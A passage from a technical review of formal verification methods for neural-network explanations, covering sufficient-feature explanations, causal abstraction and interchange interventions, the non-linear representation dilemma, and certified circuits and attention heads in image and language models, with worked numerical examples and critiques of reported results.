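| GTSRB traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. The team also tested two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which judge sufficiency by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of its explanations were sufficient on any dataset, compared with at most 22% for SIS. Neither method was designed to guarantee sufficiency, but the results show how often sampling misses a change that would alter the prediction.

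*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids testing features one at a time. This is hard because it may be safe to let either of two features vary alone, but not both together. If the two-neuron network answered "low" for y up to 2.5, either input could vary while the other stayed at 0, since y would never exceed 2. But if both varied, y could reach 3.8, which is above the limit.

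Their program keeps all the neurons and computes a simple upper limit on the network's output. For each wrong answer, it limits how far that answer's logit can rise above the right one's:

baseline + the largest possible contribution of each freed feature

If this sum is at most 0 for every wrong answer, the program can free the whole group of features at once. The verifier for the four-input function used a similar sum.

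On one traffic-sign network, the program kept an average of 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, while an existing method that uses exact verification kept 338 and took 185 seconds. On a second traffic-sign network, the program was again faster but kept more features, 333 against 313. The upper limits can also be too loose to free any feature, because the baseline may already be above 0. Boumazouza and colleagues still obtained the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

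### Is a merged network an explanation?

An automatically merged network probably qualifies as an explanation by the standards of Gross and colleagues, because it can greatly reduce the computation needed for a sound proof and its level of detail suits the property being proved. It is less likely to qualify if an explanation has to be something a person can follow.

In the two-neuron example, the merged neuron is easy to describe because it just adds the inputs and doubles the result. In an ACAS Xu network, a merged neuron may stand for dozens of neurons that share only the direction in which they push the output. Its incoming weights are the most extreme in the group and may come from a different neuron for each input, so the original network may not compute its value anywhere. The abstraction puts a bound on the network's output without describing how the network computes it.

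Ladner and Althoff's ranges are easier to interpret, since they show that certain neurons hardly vary for these inputs. But this usually holds only for one image and its close neighbours. A different input set generally requires a new reduced network, although the program can reuse one on any subset of the original inputs. Once a simulated quadrotor drone was hovering steadily, Ladner and Althoff reused a reduced controller for 60% of the remaining steps. Wu and colleagues' idealised network, by contrast, covers every input pair because of a symmetry that merging similar neurons would not reveal.

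Abstraction can prove more than local properties. One of the ACAS Xu properties, for example, covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away. Most of the image results, however, concern tiny changes to one picture, which affects how to interpret the sufficient features. Bassan and colleagues show a traffic sign whose red ring could be left out of the explanation, and suggest that the ring is not very important. But each pixel could change by only 0.01, so the proof covers only slight changes to the ring and leaves open whether the network would recognise the sign without it.

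The radius also has a large effect on the explanation's size. For MNIST, the average number of pixels kept rose from 59 at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. The order in which the program tries the pixels matters too. It kept 153 on average when it started with those that least affect the output, and 231 when it followed their order in the image. Both orders give minimal explanations, meaning that no single pixel can be removed, so the same prediction may have many different minimal explanations.

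There is some evidence that the features make sense to people. On traffic signs, 93% of the features in Bassan and colleagues' explanations lay within the area that people marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. But a set of pixels does not explain the network's mechanism. Whether the set is sufficient depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same sufficient sets.

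Some abstractions therefore pass the proof test without providing much understanding. This weakens but doesn't refute Gross's suggestion that nobody can find reasonably short proofs without understanding the network. The automatic methods proved different properties of different networks, mostly over small regions, and their savings were far smaller than the factor of at least 30,000 that the cubic proof achieved.

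## Does passing causal tests amount to a proof?

The automatically merged networks could be used to prove facts about outputs while revealing little about the mechanism. Causal tests, like those Stander and colleagues ran to support their coset account, examine the mechanism directly. We can use the theory of causal abstraction to work out which causal results would prove something.

### Two models and a map between them

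In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat both the network and its explanation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations, and the explanation's variables are the steps of a short algorithm. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a map from that group's values to the variable's values. Activations with no counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover group.

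An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on the aligned activations,

translate(network after i) = algorithm after translate(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change first and applying it to the algorithm. A causal abstraction therefore has to match the network's output and every aligned intermediate step, whereas an over-approximation only has to stay at or above the output.

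### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three digits, and the explanation is "it computes s = x₁ + x₂, then adds x₃". An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, then s is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Running the algorithm on the base with s set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then records the network's activations for s on the source, inserts them into a run on the base, and checks whether the output is 12.

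Here are two networks that both add perfectly:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output after swapping h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x₁ + x₂ | x₃ | h₁ + h₂ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network B | x₁ | x₂ + x₃ | h₁ + h₂ | 4 + 5 = 9 |

If the explanation aligns s with h₁, network A passes and network B fails, even though their ordinary outputs match on all 1,000 possible inputs.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Network A scores 100% over all one million pairs of base and source. Network B takes only x₁ from the source, while the algorithm takes both x₁ and x₂, so they agree only when the base and source have the same x₂, which happens in 10% of pairs. Aligning s with h₂ instead lowers the score to 6.7%.

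Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) is a related test that replaces activations with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. In the addition example, the activations for s on the input 1, 2, 3 could come from 3, 0, 7, because s is 3 on both, and the activations for x₃ could come from 8, 8, 3. Network A still outputs 6, but network B outputs 3 + 11 = 14. Activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation come from random inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after resampling.

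*Causal scrubbing* defines the behaviour to explain as the average of a function over a distribution, and Gross and colleagues prove properties of the same form. But scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of the network with sampled values, whereas a sound verifier has to account for the worst possible values. The average can also hide changes, since a scrubbed network may be right as often as the original but on different inputs. Geiger and colleagues add that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm, so it doesn't establish that changes to the algorithm correspond to changes to the network.

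### What a passed test proves

If the network and the algorithm give the same output on every input, any input-output property of the algorithm also holds for the network. This step relies only on ordinary runs, which are interchange interventions where the base and the source are the same input. Interventions where they differ provide evidence about the mechanism but add nothing to a proof of accuracy.

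Checking every case would be a proof about the explanation, but a long one. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate exact causal abstraction on a small network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so 81 runs are enough to prove the network's accuracy by brute force. There are 6,561 combinations of a base input and one source input. Swapping both intermediate values independently requires two sources, which raises the number of combinations to 531,441. The full causal check therefore takes thousands of times more runs than proving accuracy.

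Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of distance, a distribution of interventions and a statistic to summarise the distances. The choice of statistic determines what the result can prove. Beckers and colleagues proposed a version in 2019 that uses the largest distance. If the network's sum is never more than 0.3 from the algorithm's, rounding always gives the right answer, by the same margin argument as for logits. An average distance of 0.3 guarantees much less, because the network could be exact on 98% of inputs and wrong by 15 on the rest.

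Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average, and researchers usually estimate it from a sample. If 10,000 random swaps produce no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 0.03%. Rare failures are still possible, and behaviour may differ on other distributions.

A high score doesn't even guarantee that the network is accurate. Suppose a network stores two copies of x₁ + x₂. If the copies differ, it outputs the first copy plus x₃, which is what the algorithm predicts after a swap, and if they match, it adds 1 to that total. The copies always match in an ordinary run, so the network's accuracy is 0%. But when a researcher swaps only the first copy, the two differ for 93.3% of random pairs, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 93.3%. The example is contrived, but it shows why researchers have to report ordinary accuracy alongside a causal score.

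The converse also fails, because a proof of accuracy need not show that the internal variables play the role an explanation gives them. Multiplying network B's layers together shows that its output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ for every input. A verifier that did this would certify 100% accuracy even if given the false explanation that the network adds x₁ and x₂ first, because the proof wouldn't use the false part. Even Wu and colleagues' verifier, which compares individual neurons, accepts differences within the margin.

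Someone who cares about the mechanism can try to prove the causal claim itself. For network A, it follows from the weights that swapping h₁ always gives x₁ + x₂ from the source plus x₃ from the base. This proves the claim for all million pairs without running any of them.

### How much freedom should the map have?

In network A, a single neuron holds s, but trained networks often spread a value over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other values. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that in early causal tests, researchers also had to guess which alignment to try, and could miss a real structure if they guessed wrong.

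A later method, distributed alignment search, learns the alignment. It applies a reversible map to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and then reverses the map. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The original version allows only rotations and similar linear maps. This restriction fits the linear representation hypothesis that networks store each concept along particular directions in activation space.

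Geiger and colleagues worry that this restriction could rule out real structure. They prefer a theory that allows any reversible map, and would test by experiment whether a particular way of dividing up the network is useful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

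| Assumption | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite | Text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer | Usually in practice, with known exceptions |
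| The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm |
| The network already solves the task | Trained, accurate networks only |

The last assumption makes the theorem narrower than the paper's summary, which refers to mapping any network to any algorithm. The theorem requires both the network and the algorithm to solve the task, so it concerns rival algorithms that give the same answers as the network.

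The proof constructs the map explicitly. Every input produces different activations, so the map can give each input a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input, because one real number can hold unlimited information. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs then produces a mixed code that no ordinary input has. The map can send this code back to any unused activations, so it is defined to use ones that make the network output whatever the algorithm requires. If a swap in the addition task should give 12, the map sends the mixed code to activations that lead to 12.

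In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only outputs it. The same construction works for every algorithm that fits the assumptions, so a perfect causal match under an unrestricted map can't show which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting because it needs complete information about the network and every input.

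### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. Their main language task uses text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

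Of the four model sizes, only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on all four while their weights were still random. For the largest model, a sufficiently complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's accuracy more closely.

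These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that fail at the task. They also don't satisfy the full definition of causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary runs as well. The score counts only runs with a swap, and the map had been trained on a million of those. As with the contrived adder, only the swapped runs were right.

The clearest evidence that causal tests can fail to distinguish algorithms comes from networks whose algorithms were known. Sutter and colleagues used a logical task that two algorithms can solve, because "(a and b) or (b and c)" is equivalent to "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to follow the first formula internally and another to follow the second, then tested each network for both algorithms.

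| Formula the network was trained to follow | Its own algorithm, linear map | The rival algorithm, linear map | Either algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| b and (a or c) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm in both cases, and the non-linear map removed almost all of the difference.

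Other results suggest that the problem has limits in practice. On the task with two pairs, now using vectors of numbers instead of shapes, non-linear maps scored over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would score about 50%. But for a third algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, the maps scored about 50% even on a trained network. They could fit 1,000 training examples for this algorithm almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so the map guaranteed by the theorem was apparently too complex to learn.

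In the main language experiment, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models therefore seem to depend on information about particular names.

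### Possible replies

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do use non-linear representations, so a rule that excludes them would sometimes miss the real mechanism. The paper connects this issue to the broader question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

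Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise, they recommend trading off a map's complexity against its score, though they know of no principled way to do so. The same problem arose in an older debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and was never resolved.

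Requiring the map to work on new inputs is more promising, since this distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. But it wouldn't necessarily distinguish between two algorithms in a trained network. In the logical task, the non-linear maps scored highly for both formulas on unseen test examples.

### Would a sound verifier have the same problem?

A sound verifier never certifies an accuracy above the model's true accuracy, whatever explanation it is given, and an alignment map is part of the explanation. If an untrained model picks the right name half the time, no map can raise its certified accuracy above 50%. A map can change the activations in a swapped run, but the verifier bounds accuracy on ordinary runs, which depend only on the weights and the input.

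Soundness alone doesn't help choose between rival algorithms in an accurate network, because the certified accuracy would be true whichever algorithm the explanation names. Proof length helps somewhat. The map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem has to encode every input separately, so a verifier that checked it entry by entry would need no less computation than brute force. A learned map is much smaller, but a verifier would still need an efficient way to bound its effect on all inputs. Under the proof test, a complicated map therefore counts against an explanation, which is one possible answer to how to trade complexity against accuracy.

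Proof length is only a partial answer. How much an explanation lengthens a proof depends on the property and on the proof techniques available, and two logically equivalent explanations can have proofs of nearly the same length. For example, one extra line turns a proof that a network computes "b and (a or c)" into a proof that it computes "(a and b) or (b and c)". The accuracy bound is the same, even though only one formula may describe the network's internal steps. An experiment could compare the shortest proofs that each formula supports for the networks Sutter and colleagues trained. If the formula a network was trained to follow consistently gave shorter proofs, proof length would be a better guide to the mechanism than this argument implies.

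The protection also disappears if the property to be proved is the causal claim under an unrestricted map. A verifier might then correctly prove that the swapped runs of an untrained model match the algorithm on some set of inputs, even though the match would reflect the map more than the model.

### Checking the internal steps as well

Another response is to compare the intermediate values directly. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object that interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing focus on final outputs and tend to omit this comparison. They propose four axioms inspired by abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions.

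They split the network and the explanation into the same number of components. An abstraction function translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretisation function translates symbols back into activations. A single computation can then run part of the network and part of the explanation.

| Axiom | What a researcher runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the input up to a given component | The network's internal state at that point |
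| Component equivalence | One component of the explanation, starting from the network's actual state | The network's next internal state |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation up to a given component, then the rest of the network | The network's final answer |
| Component replaceability | The network with one component replaced by the explanation's version | The network's final answer |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The prefix axioms are there because errors can build up. If each of ten components matches 99% of the time, the whole chain may match only 90% of the time.

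Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The formulas are 2-SAT problems with ten clauses and up to five variables. Each clause joins two terms with "or", as in "x₀ or not x₁", and the formula is true only if every clause is true. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

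Their explanation describes a brute-force search. The first layer stores each clause at the position of its second term. The variables can be set in 32 ways, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to whether the formula is true under particular settings. The output step works like a logical "or", so one strongly active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description lists choices for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent cases where satisfying a formula in a certain way makes a neuron less active. The percentages below are upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence.

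| Part of the explanation | Internal state differs | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Output step | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The simple version predicts which neurons are active less accurately but preserves the network's answers better. It would therefore score higher on a test of final answers alone, despite being less faithful to the internal state. This can happen because several neurons may respond to the same formula, and one is enough for the right answer.

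The results also depend on how the researchers translate between symbols and activations. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but gave each active neuron a value of 2 when they inserted the explanation's predictions into the network. Without this amplification, the simple version changed 13.5% of answers instead of 0.3%, and the decision trees changed 24.9% instead of 1.3%. This choice allows much less freedom than an arbitrary non-linear map, but it raises the same concern that a good score may partly reflect the translation.

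The result of a causal test also depends on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda and colleagues' 2023 explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 and has continuous intermediate values. When they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, they found no mismatches. When they rounded the second component's values to one decimal place, none of the states matched. The looser definition ignores differences that have no effect, but it also makes the test of the internal state close to another test of the output.

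The axioms come from program analysis, but they provide statistical evidence, not proofs. The 0.004% for the first layer, for example, is an upper bound on the error rate, estimated from 80,000 test formulas that produced no mismatches. Ten clauses over five variables can be written in up to 10²⁰ ways, so even a tiny error rate could leave an enormous number of exceptions. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and running all of them would have replaced the estimate with an exact count.

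Palumbo and colleagues used an automatic solver, Z3, to check whether their descriptions of the neurons handle all 2-SAT formulas correctly. This corresponds to the first module of Elboher and colleagues' two-module proofs. The second module would have to use the weights to bound how far the transformer can depart from the explanation on any formula, but testing the axioms only measures that difference on a sample of formulas.

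## Can a circuit be certified over a whole region of inputs?

In 2026, several groups used neural network verifiers to prove mechanistic claims for every input in a continuous region, instead of testing them on a sample. Hadad and colleagues did this for circuits in image networks, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) did so for attention heads in language models.

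### Changing the input and changing everything else

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees, one for changes to the input and one for changes to the components outside the circuit.

A circuit is input-robust if

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z in a stated region, where δ is a chosen tolerance. The components outside the circuit keep fixed values, which are zeros in the experiments. The region consists of small boxes around a few images, and within a box every pixel can vary by up to a chosen radius.

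A circuit is patching-robust if its output on an input x stays within δ of network(x) whenever the values outside the circuit are replaced with those the network computes on an input z in the region. This answers the objection that zeros are arbitrary, because the network really computes every replacement value.

A circuit can be patching-robust without being input-robust. Suppose a network adds two components, h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = 0.5x₂, and the proposed circuit is h₁ alone. The input is (1, 0.2), each coordinate can vary by 0.1, and the tolerance δ is 0.12. At this input, the network gives 3.1 and the circuit gives 3, so the circuit passes a test at that point. But when x₂ is 0.3, the gap is 0.15, so the circuit is not input-robust. It is patching-robust because patching h₂ with any value it takes in this region, from 0.05 to 0.15, keeps the output within 0.05 of 3.1.

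### Running the circuit and the network side by side

To check input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. They call this a siamese encoding and run a verifier on it.

A verifier can prove a tighter bound by using the fact that the network and the circuit receive the same input. In the example, the network's output ranges from 2.75 to 3.45 over the region and the circuit's from 2.7 to 3.3. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.75. A verifier that tracks both outputs as functions of the same x₁ can cancel the 3x₁ terms and find the true maximum difference of 0.15.

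For patching robustness, the circuit half runs on the fixed input x while the full-network half runs on a varying input z, and extra connections copy the full network's values into the positions outside the circuit. To certify both guarantees at once, Hadad and colleagues use three copies: the circuit, the network it has to match, and the network that supplies the replacement values.

### How often sampled circuits fail

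A greedy search finds the circuits. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer, removing each component if the circuit still passes the check without it. In the sampled version, the check compares logits on three images of the same class. In the certified version, the verifier must prove the match over the boxes around those images. The team found about 100 circuits of each kind per dataset. TaxiNet, the only network here that isn't a classifier, guides a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway.

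| Dataset | Components in the network | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

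All the certified circuits are robust, because the search never removes a component without a proof. On average, they have one to three more components than the sampled circuits, and finding them takes about 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10.

The comparison favours certification somewhat, because the sampled search uses only three unaltered images. A search that also tried random or adversarial changes to them might find more robust circuits with little extra computation, though without a guarantee. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a match. The main classification tests compare only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 on GTSRB. When Hadad and colleagues instead tested on MNIST whether the winning digit stayed far enough ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, up from 19.2%.

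The results for patching are similar. The table compares the certified search with sampled searches that replace outside values with zeros or averages.

| Dataset | Robust, zeros | Robust, averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
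| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

The robustness figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of all checks on CIFAR-10. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits keep 65.6 of the network's 72 filters, so they hardly simplify it.

On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others, probably because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. If the region is a single point, the replacement values are the network's own, and a circuit with no components would pass. An empty circuit can also pass in a larger region if the tolerance is large enough. In the two-component example, replacing both h₁ and h₂ moves the output by at most 0.35, so the empty circuit is patching-robust for a δ of 0.4. In a later experiment, Hadad and colleagues' search removed every component of the MNIST network,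 and they excluded that case from the results. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore only mean that the network's output barely changes in the region.

Certifying a circuit over a larger region can require including nearly the whole network, and such a circuit doesn't explain much. When every MNIST pixel could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, no sampled circuit was input-robust, and the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average circuit size from 6.8 to 7.9 of the 8 filters.

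### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that matches the network, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components using XOR, an operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and the components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

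Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
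| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing only v₂ leaves v₃ uncancelled, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful. In the last two rows, one circuit copies x₂ and the other recovers it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Neither circuit contains the other, and the network performs both computations, so minimality can't determine which is the network's mechanism.

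Stronger notions of minimality need more checks, each of which may take a verifier many seconds. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while one greedy pass takes 72 checks. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but can take up to 2,628 checks.

If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a property called monotonicity, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR example isn't monotonic, because v₁ is faithful and v₁ with v₂ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under two conditions when the circuit has to be input-robust and patching-robust at once. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange. The network must also be able to produce, on a single input, any combination of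 internal values that it produces separately on different inputs. This second condition is a strong assumption. If two neurons both copy x₁, for instance, no single input gives one of them 0.1 and the other 0.2. Trained networks will often violate this condition, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee subset-minimality.

With monotonicity, a verifier can also find a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Suppose that removing component c breaks the match, and so does removing a and b together. Every faithful circuit must then contain c and at least one of a and b, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues collected such groups, each of up to three neurons, for 50 MNIST images, which took thousands of checks per image. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as the lower limit, so under the theorem's assumptions no smaller circuit would be faithful.

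### What follows about the network

These certificates are proofs about an explanation, so they don't reduce the computation needed to prove anything about the network. They do give confidence in the circuit, because they guarantee that its output stays within the tolerance of the network's for every image in the region, even one chosen to make the two differ.

Reusing a certificate could, in principle, justify the computation needed to produce it. Once a verifier has shown that every logit of the circuit stays within δ of the network's, one could prove further properties on the smaller circuit and carry them over to the network. The main certificates can't be used this way to prove which class the network picks, because they cover only the correct class's logit. Hadad and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 4 on every logit for MNIST. At that tolerance, the margin rule guarantees that the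 network shares the circuit's top answer only if that answer leads by more than 8. The certified circuits kept 28.1 of the 31 neurons on average, so checking them instead of the network would save very little computation.

Each circuit also describes the network's behaviour only around three pictures, whereas the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues covers all 16.8 million possible input sequences.

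### Does an attention head keep its target?

Researchers often describe an attention head by the token that receives most of its attention. Zhang and colleagues certify that this token stays the same as long as no coordinate of the vectors representing the input tokens changes by more than ε.

Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so the proof can compare scores instead of weights. For each competing token, let Δ be its score minus the target token's score. If Δ is negative for every competing token throughout the region, the target token always has the largest attention weight there.

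In the first layer, a score is the product of a query and a key. If nothing but linear steps come before them, Δ is a quadratic function of the changes. Writing each change as ε times a number αₖ between −1 and 1 gives

Δ = c + Σₖ aₖαₖ + Σₖ Hₖₖαₖ² + Σₖ<ₗ 2Hₖₗαₖαₗ

Here c is the value of Δ on the original input. Each squared αₖ lies between 0 and 1, and each product of two lies between −1 and 1, so Δ is at most

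c + Σₖ |aₖ| + Σₖ max(0, Hₖₖ) + Σₖ<ₗ 2|Hₖₗ|

Take Δ = −1 + 0.3α₁ − 0.2α₂ + 0.1α₁² + 0.06α₁α₂. The limit is −1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.06 = −0.34, which certifies the target. Doubling ε doubles the linear coefficients and quadruples the quadratic ones, so the limit rises to 0.64 and the certificate fails. In this case the competitor can win, because Δ reaches 0.16 when α₁ is 1 and α₂ is −1. GPT-2 also rescales each vector before computing queries and keys. This step isn't linear, so the method adds a further error term for it.

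### Two heads with the same label

Zhang and colleagues used this test on a published claim about GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in its first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a word's second appearance to its first. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that repeat a name and tested each head at the name's second appearance.

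| Head | Behaves as labelled on the original sentence | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

At the smallest radius, head 0.10 provably keeps its target in every sentence, while head 0.1 does so in only one. Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing this difference as invisible to inspection of single inputs, because such inspection already shows that head 0.1 fits its label on only 36 of the sentences. Certification also shows that the head's target is insecure on nearly all of those 36.

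If the bound is too loose, the method can fail to certify a case even though the target can't change. But the bound seems to be only slightly loose in this layer. In a separate test across all the layer's heads, at a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases, and an adversarial search failed to change the target in 72.7%. If the certificates are sound, the true share of cases where the target can't change must lie between these two figures.

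A stable target also doesn't show that a head does anything useful. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which don't have the duplicate-token label, both kept their targets on all 60 sentences at a radius of 0.001. A head that always attended to the first token would also keep its target. In a two-head network that Zhang and colleagues trained to find a marked token, removing the more stable head left accuracy at 100% under attack, while removing the other head lowered it to 90% at the larger radii.

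The regions are tiny compared with the distance between words. In BERT-tiny, another of the models tested, the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of that distance, so no other sentence falls inside the region. To test a more meaningful region, Zhang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence. The certified rates in BERT-tiny's first layer were then 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases.

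### Where the proof becomes an estimate

To certify a head in a later layer, the method must first bound what the earlier layers do to the region. Zhang and colleagues approximate those layers by a linear function at the original input and add a remainder for the error. A proof needs an upper limit on this remainder, but they only estimate the limit. They measure how the slopes change at 30 points in the region, take the largest change and multiply it by a safety factor. The true maximum may lie at a point they didn't sample, so the later-layer results are weaker than the first-layer proofs, although Zhang and colleagues describe all of them as sound.

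In a test of whether GPT-2's predicted next word stays the same, an adversarial search overturned two certificates that relied on a safety factor of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, and the search then contradicted none of the 450 checks on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is useful evidence, but they chose the new factor to fix failures among those same checks.

They also have a formula that gives a guaranteed limit on the remainder, and they note that the sampled estimate is at most 1.33% of it. This doesn't show that the estimate is safe, because an estimate far below the limit could be close to the true error or well under it. Using the guaranteed limit would restore the proof, but it is at least 75 times larger than the estimate, so most certificates would fail.

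Some figures suggest problems even in the first layer. A second query tests whether chosen tokens keep at least a fifth of a head's attention. On GPT-2, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified this in 85.4% of cases, but it survived the adversarial search in only 44.8%. A sound method can't certify more cases than survive an attack. Zhang and colleagues write that the search disrupted attention in cases the method had certified. The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 relies on the other query, for which the certified rates in this layer stayed below the share of cases that survived the search.

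### Other objects to certify

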